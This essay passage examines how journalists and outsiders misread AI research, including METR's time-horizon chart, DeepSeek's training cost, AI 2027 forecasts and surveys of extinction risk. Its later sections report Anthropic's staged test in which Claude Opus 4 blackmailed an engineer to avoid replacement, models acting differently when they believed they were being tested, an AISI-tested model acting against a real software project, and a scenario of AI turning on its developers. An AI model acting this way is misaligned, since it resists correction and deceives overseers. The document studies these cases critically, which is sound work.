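The 12 hours measure the human labour that the model could replace. Models are usually much faster than people, so the model does not spend 12 hours on a 12-hour task. The figure is also not a sharp cutoff, since the model fails at some ten-minute tasks and succeeds at some that would take a person a working week.

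Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on who checks the work. According to a comment on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a programmer who reviews every result from a system with a 16-hour horizon may find it transformative, because they can keep the successes and throw away the rest, but a business that sends the output straight to customers can't use it. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. If the curve for Opus 4.6 held that far out, the model would reach 98% on tasks of about one minute. But METR doesn't think its data can support such estimates, and says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths.

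METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is eleven times the bottom. In the January note, one of the chart's main authors writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last one.

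He lists many other limits:

- Horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.
- The original set had only about 170 tasks, and too few of them took longer than two hours to measure newer models well.
- METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require them to work with others.
- Leading engineers would finish the tasks faster than the professionals whom METR timed.

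*This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, which MIT Technology Review published in February 2026, reported similar warnings. Sydney Von Arx of METR's technical staff told the magazine that there are "a bunch of ways" in which people read too much into the graph, as quoted by Derek Thompson, a journalist who wrote his own list of myths about it. In the magazine article, the researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji also questioned the vertical axis, because a task that takes longer is not necessarily harder.

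METR had stated the most important of these limits from the start. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus attacks the chart but accepts that the paper made no claim about tasks in general. He blames the social media posts for making that claim. If he is right, people who relied on the posts were misled because they hadn't read the paper itself.

Other people knowingly went beyond the paper. The writer Benjamin Todd points out that most valuable work, unlike METR's tasks, is ill-defined and depends on context, and that this helps explain why AI has not yet automated much office work. But he argues that the chart suggests this is about to change. METR, in a note, calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", because the tasks do not settle what such a horizon would mean. Todd has plainly noticed the caveat, but he and METR disagree about how far to extend the trend. *AI 2027*,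 a scenario, also based forecasts on the chart.

Some critics think the measurement itself is unsound. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the software tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers. It credits METR for being open about the first problem, but less so for the second. The January note does admit that few tasks have more than a handful of human timings and that some have only estimates. It also reports a colleague's worry that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. If METR has misjudged how long those tasks take, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

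The shape of the curve is another weak point. A commenter on the forum post *How to game the METR plot* refitted it without forcing success to approach 100% on the easiest tasks. When they also left out METR's set of very short tasks, the curve levelled off at about 70% success, which is implausibly low for trivial tasks. METR's author agrees that the error ranges become very wide without the short tasks.

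He replies that the chart was always meant to show a trend. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, and random errors in the human timings hardly change the slope. He still stands by the doubling time and by a projection that models will reach a horizon of one working month in 2030. His defence seems a fair reply to complaints about the figure for one model. It is less convincing against Transformer's charge that the tasks are unrealistic, because a steady rise on contrived tasks could still overstate progress on real ones.

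Most of what the chart's readers missed was in the source, and METR kept repeating it. METR did not know some of the other facts either. For example, OpenAI found that the price of freelance software jobs, which should roughly track the hours they take, did not predict whether a model could do them, and METR's author says he still doesn't know why. The details of the human sample are the closest thing to information that insiders had and readers lacked, but METR did disclose them, and the dispute is about how prominently.

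### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report on its language model V3. The report gives the training time as 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

The report also states that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes the cost of earlier research and of trial experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure is a notional rent, because DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster, and it does not include salaries.

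Specialists noticed V3's tiny budget immediately, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, commented on it the day DeepSeek released the model. The wider public took little interest until late January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and its chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Commentators then compared the "$6 million" with the billions that American companies were spending on AI. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, losing nearly $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

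The comparison was poor because it set the cost of a single successful run against budgets that also covered buildings, chips, staff and failed experiments. The figure was also for V3, not R1, the new model that had caused the excitement. In September 2025 *Nature* published a version of the R1 paper that put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. Some headlines then gave that as the cost of training R1, although building it that way required first paying for V3.

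The misread number does not explain all of Nvidia's fall. DeepSeek's models were good and cheap to run, and an investor who had read the report closely might still have sold, fearing that companies would need fewer chips. The figure had also been public for a month before many more people started paying attention in January.

This case offers little support for Collins's argument. DeepSeek stated the exclusion in the same passage as the total, and understanding it takes no technical training or industry contacts. Regular readers already knew that a published training cost usually covers only the final run, but newcomers could have learned from DeepSeek's sentence that this one did. DeepSeek knew how much the earlier research cost but did not publish it, so a reader who found the caveat could tell that the number was too low, but not whether the missing amount was small or many times the published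 total.

### The joke reply to Apple

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. In another puzzle, pairs of people had to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who could be left with whom. Past a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero.

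The paper spread quickly. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* quotes an entrepreneur announcing that Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models do not reason at all. A reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, then appeared on arXiv with "C. Opus", Anthropic's model Claude Opus, as its first author. The human author, Alex Lawsen, worked on AI grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy.

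VentureBeat presented the reply as a new paper in the debate. 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple's LLM 'reasoning collapse' study* (2025) called it a detailed rebuttal and listed its arguments one by one. A few days later Lawsen published a post called *When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral*. The Decoder reports that he called the paper a joke full of errors and its success "kind of scary".

The joke included an argument about length. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and can produce only a limited number at once. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) preserves the original calculation in an appendix to its corrected version. The calculation assumed that a model had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which takes about 5 × 4^N tokens for N disks. A model with a limit of 64,000 tokens would then run out at six or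 seven disks, close to where Apple had seen the models fail, so the limit seemed to explain the failures neatly.

Readers pointed out that models write the list only once, at about ten tokens a move, so nine disks need only 5,110 tokens and a limit of 64,000 is enough for twelve. A patient reader could have checked this arithmetic without knowing anybody in AI. In the corrected version, Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before they ran out of room, but argues instead that they chose to stop early, citing one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". In 9to5Mac's version of that quotation, the model stops "to save tokens", which fits the original argument better.

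The reply also argued, correctly, that Apple had marked models as failing when the puzzle was impossible. Apple had kept the boat at three places while adding more pairs of people, and with three places the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, confirmed the mistake and reran the test with solvable puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 100 pairs across with a four-place boat, though it struggled with five pairs and three places. The researchers also tested the argument about length by asking for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still struggled at around eight disks, so Apple seems to have been at least partly right about that puzzle. Gemini was not one of the models in Apple's main comparison, so the two sets of results are hard to compare exactly.

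In the September 2025 version of their paper, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, who work on robotics at Spain's national research council, describe Lawsen as leading the defence of the models. He had explained the joke about three months earlier. *Noosemia* (2025), a paper on why people attribute intentions to AI, calls Lawsen's reply a direct rebuttal. In November a machine-learning journal club in Austin discussed it as the work of Anthropic researchers. The club's write-up, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shin, 2025), carries a correction from six days later, after a colleague at Anthropic told Shin the reply was satire.

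Readers did not know that the author intended the paper as a joke. The acknowledgements hint at it by thanking Claude for "doing the bulk of the writing" and making fun of its punctuation. But they also thank several well-known AI researchers, the footnotes correct real errors, and the conclusion makes sensible recommendations, so nobody could safely infer a joke from the text. For a few days only Lawsen and the people he had told knew, which fits Collins's account well. After that his intention was in print, though not in the paper. Shin learned of it months later through a personal contact, much as Collins would predict, but anyone could have found it by searching for Lawsen's name.

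Experience in the field would not necessarily have helped a reader spot the joke. Tim Kellogg (2025) quotes the part of Lawsen's post in which an AI researcher tells him that reviewers regularly receive conference submissions of about this quality. Lawsen had meant the paper as obvious satire, but to reviewers it looked like ordinary weak work. An experienced reviewer might therefore have rightly dismissed the paper as weak while still believing that its author was serious. Lawsen had not known how low the standard of submissions was, and he could not have learned this from arXiv.

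Marcus caught the joke in the reply to Apple within days, and mocked the people who were still sharing it as if it were real. He had argued for decades that neural networks reason badly, so he had good reason to look for faults in the reply. He then said that Apple's paper still looked basically correct, but did not discuss the impossible puzzles. Knowing that Lawsen was joking helped readers judge how much work had gone into the reply, but the river puzzle was still impossible to solve.

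Readers could instead have read a serious reply by Lawrence Chan of METR, the forum post *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. Chan argued that a model which cannot list more than 32,000 moves without a mistake can still write a short program that does, and that the puzzles are weak evidence of how models handle practical work. Lawsen had also thanked Chan, among other researchers, for comments on the joke, so a reader who checked its acknowledgements for signs of credibility would have been reassured.

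## Forum posts, scenarios, surveys and safety tests in the AI risk debate

Chan answered Apple in a forum post, and much of the writing on whether advanced AI could kill people or take power from them also appears in forum posts. Three websites host a lot of it. LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, began with essays on how to reason well. The Alignment Forum is for technical work on making AI systems do what people intend. Only approved members can post there directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

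### How the forums work

Forum posts are published without peer review. Readers then vote on them, and they can vote on comments separately for whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it. The public scores and replies therefore provide some of what Collins finds missing from journals. The scores are a rough guide, though, because not all voters are researchers and people also reward posts for being entertaining.

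Writers treat forum posts as drafts. Many posts begin with an "epistemic status", where the writer states how confident they are or how much work went into the post. The EA Forum has held a Draft Amnesty Week to encourage people to publish unfinished posts.

Corrections to forum posts appear in the text or the comments. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response to a well-known scenario, stated that, with one possible exception, nobody associated with the scenario expected AI to advance as fast as it depicts. A commenter replied that they did not expect it either. Someone from the scenario's team added that they now thought the race between AI companies was closer than they had realized. A bracketed note in the post credits Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, with pointing out that trouble in Taiwan's chip industry would slow AI only after a delay.

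People also change their minds quickly. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) placed their own forecasts between those of two well-known forecasters. After looking at their numbers more carefully, the commenter wrote that this placement had not been very accurate and that their views weren't very stable.

An outsider can therefore quote a post accurately and still misrepresent the writer's opinion. Unlike the physicists' verdict on Weber's 1996 paper, the missing information is often easy to find, either further down the page or in a later post by the same person.

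### What researchers settle in private

If Collins's account fits AI safety, we would expect researchers in the field to settle many questions in conversation and leave only traces in print. Only a few first-hand statements suggest this, and the clearest come from one small group, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

Eli Lifland, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, published a history of his predictions in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Most of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In mid-2024 Lifland moved his median date for AGI, the date by which he gave it a 50% chance of arriving, from 2038 to 2035. He writes that he has forgotten why, but thinks it was at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around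 people who expected AGI sooner. Three years earlier he had generally assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates.

In August 2025, his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo gave a later date, the day after a conversation with Greenblatt. In the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo bases his estimate of how much AI speeds up programmers partly on a private estimate of Greenblatt's. He also assumes that this speed-up is growing more slowly than company surveys suggest, partly in deference to Greenblatt and Lifland's subjective sense that it is. Lifland changed some of his settings because of an evaluation that another organisation had not yet published.

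The forecasters list these inputs, so an outsider could learn that they existed but could not check them. The statements also concern estimates of dates, and none describes researchers learning from colleagues which papers to ignore, which Collins observed among physicists. There seems to be no comparable study of AI safety researchers, so the evidence that they have such an oral culture is thin. Lifland's recollection suggests that the people someone spends time with influence their opinions, but it gives no reason to think that his own opinion became more accurate.

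### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 the company is improving its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. During 2027 its systems automate programming and then research, and by the end of the year they are superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

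China steals one of OpenBrain's models, so the company and the American government fear losing their lead if they slow down. Meanwhile, the company's own researchers find signs that its newest AI is working against them. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and humans remain in control. The group wrote the first ending as the more plausible one and recommends neither.

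When AI 2027 was published, none of its five authors had 2027 as a median date for AGI. It was the mode, or most likely single year, and a forecast's mode and median can differ by years. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, because the cumulative chance is only 47% by the end of 2029 and passes 50% the following year.

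Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began writing, but it moved to 2028 shortly before publication. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the group kept the earlier date because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and changing it would be annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would make it faster than about four-fifths of the futures they considered possible.

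Lifland's history gives these medians for AGI:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The term means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. By the summer update, both forecasters' dates were slightly earlier still. The group estimated that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

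Writers can easily quote an old forecast as a new one. In *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview published in August 2026, Lifland gives Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder as 2029, a figure the group had already replaced. Lifland warns that the dates might have become earlier and tells listeners where to find current ones. A journalist who assumed the forecast was as recent as the episode would still have reported an outdated figure.

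#### How the press took the date

Some early coverage was careful. The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), published the week *AI 2027* launched, called it a detailed fictional scenario about what could happen. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat introduced Kokotajlo more dramatically on his podcast, as the author of a forecast suggesting that "some kind of machine god" might arrive by 2027.

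Larger errors followed around the start of 2026, after the group released a new forecasting model. Lifland lists mistakes in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post, the Daily Mirror and Inc. Some articles implied that the group had been confident of reaching a milestone in 2027. Most compared the old mode with a new median, which made the delay look longer than it was. Most also attributed the default dates on the group's website to Kokotajlo, although a note there identified the settings behind them as Lifland's.

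The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". A few lines later it quoted Kokotajlo's statement that the group's dates were already later than 2027 when the group published them, which corrected that comparison. The article was right that the forecasts had slipped, since Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years.

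The scenario's first footnote and Alexander's post stated the difference between mode and median from the first day, but it was easy to miss. The introduction to the PDF edition calls it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, and doesn't give anyone's median. On the website, a note inside *AI 2027* describes AI going from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans during 2027, and calls this "roughly our median guess". The phrase seems to refer to how fast AI improves once it reaches that stage, because the same sentence allows for a pace up to five times slower or faster, but a reasonable reader could take it to refer to the year.

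In November 2025 the group added a paragraph about the mode to the introduction on its website. Lifland accepts that the group had not displayed the old medians or the new mode very prominently. He also told Filan that people focused on the date more than the group had expected, partly because of the title. Journalists missed a fact that was in the source, but the group had made it hard to notice.

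#### What only the authors knew

Outsiders had more trouble finding out how much the scenario depended on the group's mathematical model. The website presented the scenario alongside several research supplements, one of which forecast when AI would surpass human programmers, so it was natural to assume that this model had produced the date.

During a forum argument about this, Kokotajlo worked out with Lifland what had happened and posted an account. He had originally chosen 2027 from his own judgement and a crude forerunner of the model. The later version, together with new evidence, moved his median to 2028, but the group kept the story's original date. By contrast, the scenario used numbers taken directly from the supplement on computing power.

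For a while only insiders knew this, as Collins's theory predicts, although they needed each other's help to remember it. After Kokotajlo posted his account in a comment, anyone who found it could read it without knowing the group.

Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal found faults in the timelines model that its builders had missed. Lifland adjusted the model in response, though he rejects titotal's view that such forecasts have little value.

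In the summer of 2026, the forecasting group admitted that it had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its documents implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had assumed that they did not. An outsider could not have learned what the forecasts meant by spending time with the team, because the team had not settled the question. The group now forecasts what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible.

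#### What Vance took from it

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the exchange in *AI #117* (2025) and takes the paper to be *AI 2027*. He is very likely right, because its author, Kokotajlo, had been Douthat's guest, but Vance named neither him nor the scenario.

After Vance said he worried about AI destroying cybersecurity and disrupting communications in space, Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause either. OpenBrain's leaders face the same dilemma at the scenario's turning point, though Vance could have come across the argument in many other places.

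He expected jobs to change relatively slowly, which is hard to reconcile with a scenario in which AI surpasses everyone within three years. So he doesn't appear to have made the journalists' mistake about 2027. It is unclear from the interview whether he read the scenario accurately and disagreed with it, or remembered only the part about China.

### Half of AI researchers and a 10% chance of extinction

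In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in The New York Times about a survey of more than 700 AI academics and researchers. They reported that half of those surveyed saw at least a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it thought it had a 10% chance of crashing.

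AI Impacts, a small research group, ran the survey in 2022. It contacted about 4,270 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them, or 17%, responded. It gave some questions only to random subsets of these people.

One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. Another asked for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause this. AI Impacts pointed out the inconsistency and suggested that it might be due to chance or to people's tendency to find a more detailed story more believable.

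The claim in The New York Times matches the second question. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell noted in April 2023 that only 162 people had answered it, so "half" meant about 81 people. But a separate question gives the claim some support. When AI Impacts asked about the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. A quarter of all respondents gave it no chance.

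A larger survey mostly answered the objection about numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported replies from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was again 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, so "half" is at the top of the range but not a wild exaggeration.

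It is less clear how reliable the answers are. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to outperform humans at every task, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For the question of when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The questions are close in meaning, so the gap of almost 70 years suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view. The researchers caution that their participants are experts in AI and have no known special skill at forecasting. Nobody has data on human extinction comparable to the crash records that aircraft engineers can use.

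A careful reader could have found most of this in AI Impacts' own report, including the response rate and the conflicting medians. Working in the field would have added little. Someone who attended these conferences might know that many people who publish there have never studied extinction, but the description of the sample already suggests this. Even people in the field don't know how the 83% who did not respond in 2022 would have answered.

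### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with a system card that described a test involving blackmail. Anthropic told the model that it was working as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

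Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of trials even when the emails indicated that the new system had the same values and was more capable.

Anthropic designed the scenario to make blackmail likely. It reported that the model strongly preferred ethical options, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, when they were available. Anthropic removed those options, so the model could only use blackmail or accept its replacement. The test could show that the model was capable of choosing blackmail under pressure, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

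TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Neither mentioned that Anthropic had invented the engineer, and someone who saw only TechCrunch's headline might have thought the model had threatened Anthropic's own staff. TechCrunch's article did explain that the company in the test was fictional, and the system card described how the test restricted the model's choices, so readers could learn how artificial the test was without contacts at Anthropic.

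Even Anthropic did not know whether the model had treated the emails as a story and supplied the ending they seemed to call for. In *Agentic Misalignment*, published a month later, Anthropic's researchers ran similar tests on 16 models from several companies and found that most of them used blackmail. In one version, they told Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55% of trials where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of trials where it concluded it was being tested.

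This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along. But a model's written conclusion may not reflect how it processed the situation, and the trials in which it called the emails real may have differed in other ways. The researchers acknowledged placing the important facts unusually close together, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

### Whether insiders were right to discount staged tests

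Some of the strongest criticism came from specialists. In July 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Lessons from a Chimp*. The paper compares research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes.

Some researchers who worked with apes read too much into striking anecdotes. A chimpanzee might produce an apt pair of signs, and its trainers would treat this as a sentence without checking how often it produced meaningless pairs. Summerfield and colleagues objected that research on AI scheming similarly relied on anecdotes, lacked proper comparison conditions and used words that attribute human motives to models. They also observed that much of the work came from a small, close-knit community whose members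 already believed that dangerous AI was near.

That last point complicates Collins's advice to rely on insiders. A person who learned the subject among researchers who study scheming would probably take the blackmail result more seriously than someone who learned it from Summerfield's group, though both groups test AI models professionally. An outsider could easily read both sides' published arguments but could not find a verdict that the field agreed on.

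*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes how a Claude model that the institute was testing acted against a real software project. The institute reports that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the situation, the model did not attack less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person.

This weakens one common reason for dismissing staged tests, that models misbehave only because they think nobody real is involved. It does not support the 84% figure, because the incident took place during a cybersecurity test with some safeguards switched off, which is very different from an office assistant threatening an engineer. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they more often stated that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much their behaviour had improved.

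Specialists who refused to treat the blackmail rate as a forecast were right, and Anthropic's own description of the test supported them. But it was too confident to assume that a model would not act against real people because the early demonstrations were contrived. Summerfield and colleagues had not assumed this, and had asked for better-controlled experiments. The institute's replays came closer to such experiments by changing what the model knew about its target and comparing the results.

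## How journalists and officials use unreviewed AI research

Specialists who disagree about staged tests can examine each other's methods, but a reporter on a deadline or an official drafting a rule usually has less time to do so. Much of the AI research that reaches them has not been peer reviewed. Researchers have counted how often preprints appear in policy work and in the news, and have tested whether readers understand a warning that a study is unreviewed. Nobody seems to have measured how often journalists or officials misjudge a paper's standing in its field.

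### Preprints in AI policy

Before a US federal agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, and consider them. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected the comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They dropped submissions shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and kept 2,664 comments.

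The comments contained 4,451 citations to research articles, and 1,867 of those (41.9%) were to papers that were still preprints when the commenter cited them. Commenters cited 921 different preprints, of which 401 (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Many of the other 520 were recent and may still have been waiting for a decision, so they were not necessarily poor.

The totals are approximate because a language model extracted the citations. When the researchers checked its output against comments they had marked by hand, about a fifth of the extracted citations were wrong, and the model had missed between a tenth and a fifth of those it should have found. There is no obvious reason for these errors to favour preprints, so the preprint share is probably more accurate than the totals.

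The 41.9% also leaves out a lot of unreviewed material. Commenters cited websites more than any other kind of source, and Tran and colleagues did not establish what most of these pages contained. The category can include company blog posts and technical reports, which an agency may find harder to assess than a preprint.

Universities cited about eight times as many articles as businesses in comments of the same length. When businesses cited their own research, 75 of 117 citations were to preprints, compared with 178 of 462 for universities. An official reading one of those 75 citations would have had to take the company's word for the result. Tran and colleagues present this pattern as something to study further, and they found no reliable difference between types of commenter in the overall share of citations that were to preprints.

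They also could not tell why commenters cited a paper or whether it influenced anyone. They mention Alexander Love, who analyzed 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may therefore acknowledge a comment that cites a misleading preprint without changing the rule.

Tran and colleagues compare their figure with Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne's finding that preprint citation in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. The two numbers may not measure the same thing. In a closely related study, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, Suh, Bang and Han (2025) searched an index of academic publications for the keywords "AI" and "policy" and counted the papers that cited at least one arXiv preprint.

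| Region | 2015 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3% | 28% | 50% | 38% |
| Europe | 5% | 22% | 41% | 38% |
| South Korea | 0% | 25% | 45% | 42% |

Under this method, a paper with one preprint among a hundred references counts as much as a paper that cites only preprints. The search may also have picked up technical work, because in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems through rewards, a "policy" is the rule a program uses to choose its actions. Suh and colleagues state that they did not study government documents. If Suh and Byrne used the same method, the rise they report from 5% to 40% reflects academics' habits and is weak evidence about officials.

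The study by Suh and colleagues is itself on arXiv, and it contains an error that a reader can catch without knowing anyone in the field. The text gives Europe's share for 2024 as 48.1%, while a table gives 38.4%. The table also lists the counts, 633 papers out of 1,647, so 38.4% is correct.

### Preprints and company claims in the news

Most of the evidence on how journalists handle preprints comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice Fleerackers, who studies science communication, and her colleagues examined 457 online stories about COVID preprints from the first months of 2020. *News media outlets vary widely in how they cover preprint studies*, published by The Journalist's Resource, reports that a little over half of the stories described the research at least once as a preprint, unreviewed, preliminary or in need of verification. The New York Times did so in fewer than half of its stories,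 while Wired and the medical site Medscape did so consistently.

More than 90% of the stories linked to the original study, so most readers could have checked its status themselves. John Inglis, who co-founded the two servers that hosted the preprints, pointed out that many reporters had just moved to the subject from other beats, and said he had since seen improvement. But in *Reporting preprints in the media during the COVID-19 pandemic*, van Schalkwyk and Dudek (2022) examined 80 articles in four South African outlets and concluded that journalists still needed to use preprints more judiciously, despite published guidelines.

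Journalists used fewer preprints after the pandemic. *Stark Decline in Journalists’ Use of Preprints Postpandemic* (Alperin, Shores and colleagues, 2024) tracked 92 outlets from 2014 to 2023. In January 2021, preprints made up 4.5% of the research these outlets mentioned, nearly twice the 2.4% expected from the earlier trend. By the end of 2023, the share was 2.1%, against an expected 3.5%, and the number of preprint mentions was 68% below the trend. Mentions of journal articles were also below their trend, but by only 35%.

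The exception was arXiv, where Alperin and colleagues estimated no decline. That estimate is very uncertain, since its margin of error allows for a fall of nearly half or a rise of similar size, and arXiv also covers physics and mathematics. Alperin and colleagues suspect that a few badly flawed COVID preprints made journalists more careful. Reporters covering AI may not have become more careful, but we can't tell from the arXiv estimate, because interest in AI was growing so quickly that they could have become choosier about AI preprints and still mentioned just as many. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied 18 popular news sites and found that attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

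Studies of AI reporting have mostly examined what prompts a story and whom it quotes. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a 2018 study of British coverage linked nearly 60% of articles to industry products, initiatives or announcements. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found a similar reliance on company news in Brazil, with specialist technology outlets concentrating on products even more than general outlets did. Specialization therefore does not always make reporting more careful, although specialist outlets did label preprints more reliably during the pandemic.

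In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI and the news, says he has noticed reporters accepting developers' claims without serious scrutiny. In the same article, Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, complains that reporters seldom return to a product to find out whether it worked. Both describe what they have seen and offer no measurements. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of three leading American dailies, whose coverage tended to be cautious and to emphasize everyday uses over speculation.

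Uncritical use of company announcements is a different failure from the one Collins describes. A reporter who rewrites a press release may never have opened the technical report, in which case he or she lacks even primary source knowledge. Some AI reporters, by contrast, are hardly outsiders. Ryazanov and colleagues mention a study of 3,098 articles in four outlets over 11 years, of which one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200.

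### What readers make of "not peer reviewed"

Journalists are often advised to tell readers when a study is a preprint. This can help only if readers know what the word means, and most do not.

In a later study, Fleerackers and colleagues asked people how they interpreted the word "preprint" in a science news story. The blogger Hilda Bastian, who used to work on the medical database PubMed, discusses the answers of 864 members of the American public in *What’s Wrong With How We Talk About Preprints?* on PLOS Blogs. They had all read a news story based on a preprint. Some versions of the story said so and explained the term, while others didn't mention it.

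Only about 10% of these people gave a technically accurate answer, even though they only had to say that the work had not been peer reviewed or did not come from a journal. Those who had just read the explanation did no better than the rest. Some thought "preprint" meant the news story itself. Others thought it meant complete and credible research that was about to appear on paper, which is nearly the opposite of the warning the journalist intended.

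*Public Understanding of Preprints*, the published account of the study, reports that a higher share, about two in five people, defined the term in line with scholarly usage. But its 1,702 definitions include those of college students, and it probably accepted looser answers than Bastian did.

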